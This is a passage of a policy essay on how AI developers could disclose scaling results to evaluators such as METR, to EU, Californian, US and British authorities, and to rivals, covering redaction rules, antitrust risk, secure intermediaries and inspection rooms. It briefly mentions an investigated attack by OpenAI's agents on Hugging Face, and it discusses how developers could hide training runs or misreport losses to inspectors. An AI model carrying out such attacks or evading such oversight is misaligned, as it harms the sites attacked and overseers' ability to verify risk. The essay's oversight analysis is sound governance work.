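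A reader of the public version can conclude that Anthropic's progress on gradable tasks has probably sped up, and that a team with access to unreleased results considers a doubling more likely than the benchmarks alone can show. The reader can't check the 80% attributed to AI, tell how far the gains extend to open-ended research, where someone has to decide which question is worth asking, or conclude much about other developers. By contrast, anyone could repeat METR staff's calculation from OpenAI's published losses, and several people soon disputed the staff's interpretation in detail.

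### Two versions of the August report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written internally. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August covering the period up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..."

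The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

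The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it would have been just as true of a speed-up of 1.2. It also made an uncertain comparison sound settled. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, an invented but fairly modest figure, the chance that the true value exceeded two would be about 46%. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, and the best guess was 1.8, the chance would still be about 25%.

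The number two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. As Cotra describes the version in force since July, the company crosses a threshold for dramatic acceleration under two conditions. Overall progress in capabilities must be, or be about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more compute or other inputs. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra thinks METR's findings indicate that it already has.

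The threshold compares progress now with progress in the past, while the sentence in the August report compares research with AI to research without it. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before, and would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI. The first ratio is 2, but the second is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. A company could then meet the first condition of its threshold while truthfully saying that AI had not yet doubled its speed. Readers of the next risk report should check which comparison the company is making.

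METR's separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This correction is a good example of what a confidential reader can contribute, because it required private figures but the public could understand it without seeing them. Learning that the answer was "roughly two" could not have helped a rival train a better model, so concern about acceleration can't justify the vaguer wording.

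However, METR published the correction late, 83 days after the August report and 113 days after the period the report covered. At twice the earlier pace, 113 days brings as much progress as more than seven months did before. METR could read the private version soon after it began work in August, so a better agreement might have let it issue a short statement as soon as it found the discrepancy. Better still, an evaluator could read a risk report before publication and have the right to add its own comment on the first page.

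In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, published in May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had based part of its argument on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

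But METR did not check everything readers might assume it had. The February report relied on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic described only in summary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not consider whether it was appropriate to leave this material out. METR (2026) did receive a version of Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that contained five passages the public could not read. An outside reader who sees a redacted passage is in a good position to judge whether its removal was justified, but will give an opinion only if the agreement calls for one.

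### Judging the next evaluator

Payment is the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses and is funded by donations. Companies do give it access to their models and free tokens, which are worth money. In the Anthropic project, METR used the tokens mostly for data analysis. Donations can also create conflicts of interest, so readers should check who the main donors are and whether they own shares in AI companies.

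An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on companies inviting it back. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so no single company could end its work by refusing access. But all of them could avoid an evaluator with a reputation for harsh findings. A contract for several years that the company could not cancel after an unwelcome report would reduce the pressure to soften findings, and a law requiring access would reduce it further.

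The evaluator's past conclusions are also evidence of its independence. METR criticised Anthropic's February report and contradicted the impression left by its August one, which an evaluator anxious to please the company would have avoided. The finding of rapid progress is harder to interpret. It was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, but it could also attract investors as the company prepared to go public.

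How much a company can safely show an outside evaluator depends on the evaluator's security. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

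Outsiders can infer little about the chance of a serious leak from two near-misses. If half of all such attacks reached sensitive information, two in a row would still miss it 25% of the time. Since even an 8% chance of a leak can outweigh the benefit of showing someone a full recipe, a developer should ask for more than a clean record. For example, it could hire specialists to attack the evaluator's systems and see how far they get.

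METR also limits what its own staff know. In February, METR (2026) described a system with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer colleagues able to find mistakes. Cotra, who has studied AI timelines for years, had to work from the same redacted report as the public. An evaluator could reduce this problem by giving access to one or two experienced reviewers who took no part in the analysis.

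METR's right to report redactions is worth copying, but it doesn't cover evidence that the evaluator never saw. An evaluator that sees everything it requests knows more, even if half of it is later redacted, than one that can publish everything but sees only what the company selects. The public report should therefore also say how many requests the company refused and, as far as possible, what they concerned.

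In September, before the Anthropic assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish their evidence, not just a trustworthy verdict. Outsiders would then have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, and not their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Other scientists could tell competent evaluators from careless or overly friendly ones. Companies could also copy each other's safety practices, which they now learn about mostly from public documents because private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally awkward.

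Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this standard when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, where a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The Anthropic assessment fell well short, partly because an investigation of a past attack contains fewer secrets about how to train better models. For scaling results, the standard will often be impossible to meet, and readers will have to depend more on the evaluator.

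A second evaluator would make that dependence less risky. Suppose each of two evaluators has a 20% chance of misreading ambiguous evidence, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that both are wrong is 4%. The chance that exactly one is wrong is 32%, and in that case their disagreement would warn the public. The benefit is smaller if both work from the same selection of files or come from the same circle of researchers. Disagreement within METR's team suggests that a second opinion would have been worthwhile here.

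Showing the second evaluator everything would nearly double the risk of a leak, so it could instead examine only the evidence behind one disputed conclusion, such as the share of the acceleration due to AI, and publish its own estimate. Some checks require no secret information. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's measurements of the research abilities of public models, and any other group with enough money could test the same models. Those measurements can contradict a claim about released models, but checking a claim about a model still inside the company requires another evaluator with access to it.

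## Showing the evidence to governments, parliaments and rival developers

An evaluator such as METR can report that a company is speeding up, but it can't make the company slow down. A government can, if it has the legal power, and rival developers can agree to slow down together. Before showing either a scaling result, a developer should ask whether the recipient can keep it secret, understand it and act on it. Few recipients can do all three well. Rival developers are the most dangerous recipients because they would understand the evidence better than anyone and could act on it the same day.

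### What the European AI Office can ask for

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe has to keep a technical file on it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see the file. The file gives the model's size, training compute, training time and test results, explains the main design choices, and describes where the training data came from and how the company filtered it. A company can't use trade secrets as a reason to refuse, but the Act obliges the Commission to keep them confidential.

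These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to test a model, and can restrict the model or take it off the European market. On paper, the AI Office therefore does well on all three counts.

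The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it, although the Act still applies to both. The safety chapter covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted copies of their safety framework and a report on each such model, though they may cut material from public versions. In the framework, each company must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now, and state its assumptions.

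Neither document asks for scaling results by name. The table compares the European rules with California's SB 53.

| Evidence | EU AI Office | California |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, parameters and tokens of a released model | Yes, on request | Not required |
| Design choices and data filtering | Yes, as a description | Not required |
| Pretraining loss by date | Not named | Not required |
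| Loss of smaller runs against compute | Not named | Not required |
| Forecast of the next risk tier | Yes, from signatories of the Code | Not required |
| Risks from models in internal use | Only in part | Yes, in summary |

The AI Office could ask for the missing curves anyway, because the Act lets the Commission demand any further information it needs to check compliance. The forecast is a good place to start. If a company expects to reach the next risk tier in nine months, the office can ask for the scaling curve behind that estimate.

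Even total compute is more useful to a regulator that can also test the model. Suppose the files show that a company used 5 × 10^25 operations to train each of two successive models, and the second scores 0.3 points higher on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built. At the rate they found, the same gain without better methods would have taken about six times as much compute. The AI Office could calculate this without seeing any losses, but it couldn't tell whether the gain came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning. It would also learn of the gain only once it could test the second model.

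Timing is the main weakness of the European rules. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be before training ends, but the full file comes later. These duties may never apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research. Anthropic's strongest internal models in autumn 2026 were of this kind, and they are the models outsiders most need to be warned about.

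### Redaction under California's law

Under SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, a developer may protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security by redacting the safety framework and model reports that the law makes it publish. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the original text for five years.

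The redaction rule is sensible for scaling results in theory, but the law hardly applies to them. A developer that leaves its loss curve out of the report has no redaction to explain. The rule would matter more if the state first listed the figures a report must contain, such as training compute and an estimate of the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the last model.

Under the law, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, by default every three months. The European file mostly leaves out this risk. California's summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, but they need not include any scaling evidence, and the office, which normally plans for earthquakes and wildfires, would need new staff to interpret such evidence. The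 attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer.

The law also doesn't set up routine inspection of the unredacted originals. Even a small inspection would have a good chance of catching unjustified redactions. Suppose a company makes 40 redactions, eight of them unjustified, and an inspector reads five of the 40 at random. The inspector has about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the eight, and the company wouldn't know in advance which five would be read. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. If California routinely inspected redactions, other governments might do the same.

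### The White House Accord

At the federal level, developers have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page document says that companies training frontier models should set up four layers of control: monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks it, and a board committee that oversees all of this.

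The audit clause would let an outsider see measurements made during training, so it could cover scaling results if the companies interpreted it broadly. But the auditor's task is to judge whether the controls work, which it could do without learning how fast the models are improving. The auditor also reports to the company's board, not to the government or the public. A board committee can keep the results confidential and act on them, but it has a duty to the company's shareholders and already has access to everything the auditor would show it.

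The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also told reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he didn't say who might sit on it. If such a board had technical staff and the power to demand documents, it would be a more useful recipient of scaling results than anything in the accord.

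CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, is the obvious federal recipient at present and is supposed to operate independently. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. A developer that shows evidence to CAISSI therefore can't be sure who else in the government will see it. An agreement could name the individuals who may read the evidence, rather than only their agency.

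People who hold posts at both a public body and an AI developer pose a similar problem. In September, Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the British government why Matt Clifford could remain chair of the public research funder ARIA while taking a senior job at Anthropic. She also asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company, deliberately or accidentally. Anthropic's rivals would have to ask the same question before showing their results to any public body with such ties.

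### The British committee's request

Britain has no law that gives the state access to frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, the lack of independent verification of safety claims, and weak controls on models that companies use internally before release. The committee also acknowledged that most leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond the reach of British law.

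The committee had already heard from the companies in person. Its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), describes a hearing on 13 October at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded the same day.

On 27 November, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, about METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne asked for the unredacted text, or some other access to the redacted material, and the basis for each redaction, by 4 December. The redacted material included indicators of algorithmic development, analyses of what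 might hold development back, and projections of future models' results, so much of what Byrne asked for was scaling evidence in the strict sense.

Anthropic refused on the last day. White (2026) wrote that the company could not provide the full report or the omitted information because the redacted information was confidential, highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. She also said that METR's findings were serious and that Anthropic broadly agreed with them.

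Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but argued that it "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He said his committee had to judge the risks to the country and needed the evidence to do so. He added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

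Byrne has the stronger argument on principle. White's reasons concern what competitors would do with the information, and members of Parliament aren't competitors. She also gave one general reason for all the redactions, although Byrne had asked about each one. If SB 53 had required METR's assessment, Anthropic would have had to say more about what it cut.

But a parliamentary committee might not keep the evidence secret. In November 2018, another Commons committee used Parliament's powers to obtain internal Facebook documents from an American businessman visiting London. A California court had sealed the documents, but the committee published about 250 pages of them the following month. Parliamentary privilege generally protects a committee from being sued over what it publishes, so Anthropic might have no remedy if Byrne's committee decided that publication was in the public interest.

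Ordinary leaks are a danger too. If each of the 11 members has an independent 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^11, or about 10.5%. Suppose the missing material would advance a rival by 2.1 months, as in the earlier example of an allocation rule, and would give the committee two months of useful warning. If there is a 20% chance that the committee acts on it, showing it to all the members produces a net gain of 0.2 × 2 − 0.105 × 2.1, or about 0.18 months. If that chance is 10%, there is a net loss of about 0.02 months. If only the chair and one adviser read it, the chance of a leak falls to about 2% and the net gain is positive in both cases, provided those two can persuade the others.

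So the committee's power to act matters as much as its discretion. It can't regulate Anthropic, but it can recommend legislation, and the government normally replies within two months. It has also called for evidence on a global convention on AI safety that Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. METR's analysis of bottlenecks bears on this plan, because a convention that takes three years to negotiate would come too late if nothing is likely to stop AI research from speeding up again within the year.

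The members would also need help with the evidence, and the AI Security Institute has people who could explain a scaling curve. Two of the institute's researchers could read the full report at Anthropic's London office and then answer the committee's questions in private. The committee would need to know whether the researchers agreed with METR and how confident they were, but not how Anthropic divides its compute.

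Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses, already reads secret material. It examines the work of the intelligence agencies under a 2013 law and removes sensitive passages from its reports before publishing them. Its remit doesn't include AI companies, but Parliament could create a similar committee for them.

Outsiders can infer little about Anthropic's motives from its refusal of the first request, because the company could reasonably fear that whatever it sent would end up on Parliament's website. It has much less reason to fear this with the second request, which is for a confidential reading by a few people. If Anthropic also turns that down, without proposing terms of its own, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that it has motives besides avoiding acceleration.

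### Why rivals would have to exchange data

Developers that want to agree on a shared limit on loss need to know roughly what each other's losses are. Suppose three companies have losses of 0.27, 0.29 and 0.31 bits per byte on a common test, and someone proposes a limit of 0.26. The leader would have to stop after a small improvement, while the third company could keep improving for much longer. Without these figures, no company can tell whether the limit will restrain a rival or only itself. After they agree, each also needs to know that the others are complying.

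American antitrust law makes both steps risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A limit on loss would delay better models for customers, a harm the law is meant to prevent. Exchanging data can harm competition even without a limit. If OpenAI learned privately that Anthropic's next model was six months away, it could postpone its own release or raise its prices, knowing that customers had no better alternative.

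Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that a defendant can't justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers who said they had to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument, though they could try to present the agreed limit as a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently.

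The car industry provides a closer precedent for companies agreeing to limit a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American manufacturers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution, and they settled by promising not to conspire. Their agreement to delay the devices protected profits at the public's expense, whereas an agreement to pause AI might protect the public. But a court would have to distinguish between these two kinds of agreement using evidence that comes mostly from the companies.

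On 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The claim looks weak if public statements are the only evidence, since competitors may say the same thing without having agreed to. Private exchanges of loss figures would give plaintiffs much more evidence. Successful plaintiffs can recover triple damages, so company lawyers have reason to be careful even when they expect to win.

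Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let developers discuss safety without this risk. Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because the need for a waiver depends on the work. Companies can compare methods for detecting deception in a model without discussing how strong their next models will be, but they would have to discuss that to set a shared limit on loss.

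In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance has a good precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law, and companies now share such information routinely. Developers could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favourable reply wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and protection from such suits is the main thing a waiver passed by Congress would add.

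The White House Accord doesn't fill this gap. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but a president can't suspend an act of Congress by signing an agreement. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled that officials' tacit approval of oil companies' scheme to support prices gave the companies no antitrust immunity.

Antitrust law also gives developers a reason to disclose their scaling results publicly. When Pachocki and Kaplan published their companies' loss curves, customers, regulators and competitors all saw them at the same time, which makes collusion harder to allege. The two companies could have revealed less to smaller rivals by exchanging the curves privately, but that would have looked much more suspicious.

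### An intermediary that releases only a comparison

An intermediary could reduce both dangers. Each developer would run the same test and send its loss to the intermediary, which would tell the group only whether anyone had crossed the agreed limit.

The choice of what to release needs care, because an average can reveal information about individual companies' results. With two companies, each can use the average and its own loss to calculate the other's exactly. With three, suppose the average is 0.290 and one company's own loss is 0.270. The other two must average (3 × 0.290 − 0.270)/2 = 0.300, so the company learns that it is probably ahead. American regulators used to regard exchanges of price and wage information in health care as safe if a third party ran them, the data were at least three months old, and each published statistic combined at least five contributors. They withdrew that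 advice in 2023. It would have worked poorly for AI anyway, because there are barely five frontier developers and a warning loses much of its value after three months.

Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a rival's results if companies may choose the questions. Suppose a rival's loss lies somewhere in a range 0.08 wide. A company that can ask whether the loss is below the midpoint, and then do the same for each remaining half, will narrow the range to 0.0025 in five questions. The intermediary should therefore set the limit and the dates of its answers in advance and accept no other questions.

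The intermediary would also have to check the figures. A cryptographic technique called secure multiparty computation lets several companies calculate a joint answer without anyone, even an intermediary, seeing the inputs. It doesn't verify that the inputs are true. Since developers could make their losses look worse on purpose, someone would still have to inspect the models and the training code, and that person would hold the secrets of every frontier developer. A single theft from the intermediary could then give the thief a collection of methods that no one company has.

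One solution is to have a different evaluator inspect each company on its premises and send the intermediary only a certified number. The intermediary would then hold only a few figures, from which a thief could learn little about how to train a model. The evaluators would need a common procedure, or one might accept an odd training method that another would reject.

Using an intermediary does not by itself protect developers from antitrust law. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents. The department's objection did not depend on landlords seeing each other's data. An intermediary for AI developers would be safer if it released nothing about prices or launch dates and the Justice Department reviewed its rules beforehand.

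### Reading the evidence without taking it away

A developer can also control how the recipient uses the evidence. In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) proposed that instead of handing over an AI system, developers let people use it through an interface that limits what they can do and stops them from copying or modifying the model. He was writing about models, but the same approach works for scaling evidence.

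A developer could put the losses and compute of several hundred training runs on its own server. A regulator would submit a program that fits a curve to the data, and would receive the exponent and its margin of error but not the individual runs. The regulator could then ask what loss the curve predicts for a run three times as large as any so far. The developer would check each answer before releasing it, because answers that are harmless separately can together reveal the result of a single run. If ten runs average a loss of 0.800, and nine of them average 0.805, the tenth must have a loss of 10 × 0.800 − 9 × 0.805 = 0.755.

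When a question requires a person to read documents, a developer can provide a secure room where an inspector reads files on a computer with no network connection and can't bring in a phone or take out notes. This works well for a full training recipe, which is too long to memorise, but badly for a short result. Anyone who had read the Chinchilla paper in such a room in 2022 could have remembered "about 20 tokens per parameter", which was most of what a rival needed.

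Inspectors also can't tell whether the room contains all the evidence. Britain had this problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. From 2010, staff at a centre in Banbury examined the company's source code, overseen by British intelligence. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre couldn't confirm that the code it had examined was the code running in Britain's networks.

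A developer could show an inspector 300 training runs and leave out the ten best. It could make such omissions harder by giving the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of each run's log when the run ends. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, but it lets the inspector detect any later changes to the log.

The inspector could look for runs that the developer never logged by comparing the logs with the capacity of the company's chips. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, or 3.5 × 10^21 per chip. If the logs show only 2 × 10^26, the company has to explain the rest. It may have used the chips to serve customers, for example, and the inspector would then need those records too.

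An inspector who reads the evidence on a server or in a secure room gains no authority to act on it. The inspector may find that a company's next model will be far stronger than the public expects, but may have signed an agreement not to tell anyone. The agreement should name an official whom the inspector may warn without the company's permission, and specify how much the inspector may reveal. A date and a predicted capability would usually be enough for the official to start preparing, and wouldn't help a rival train a better model.
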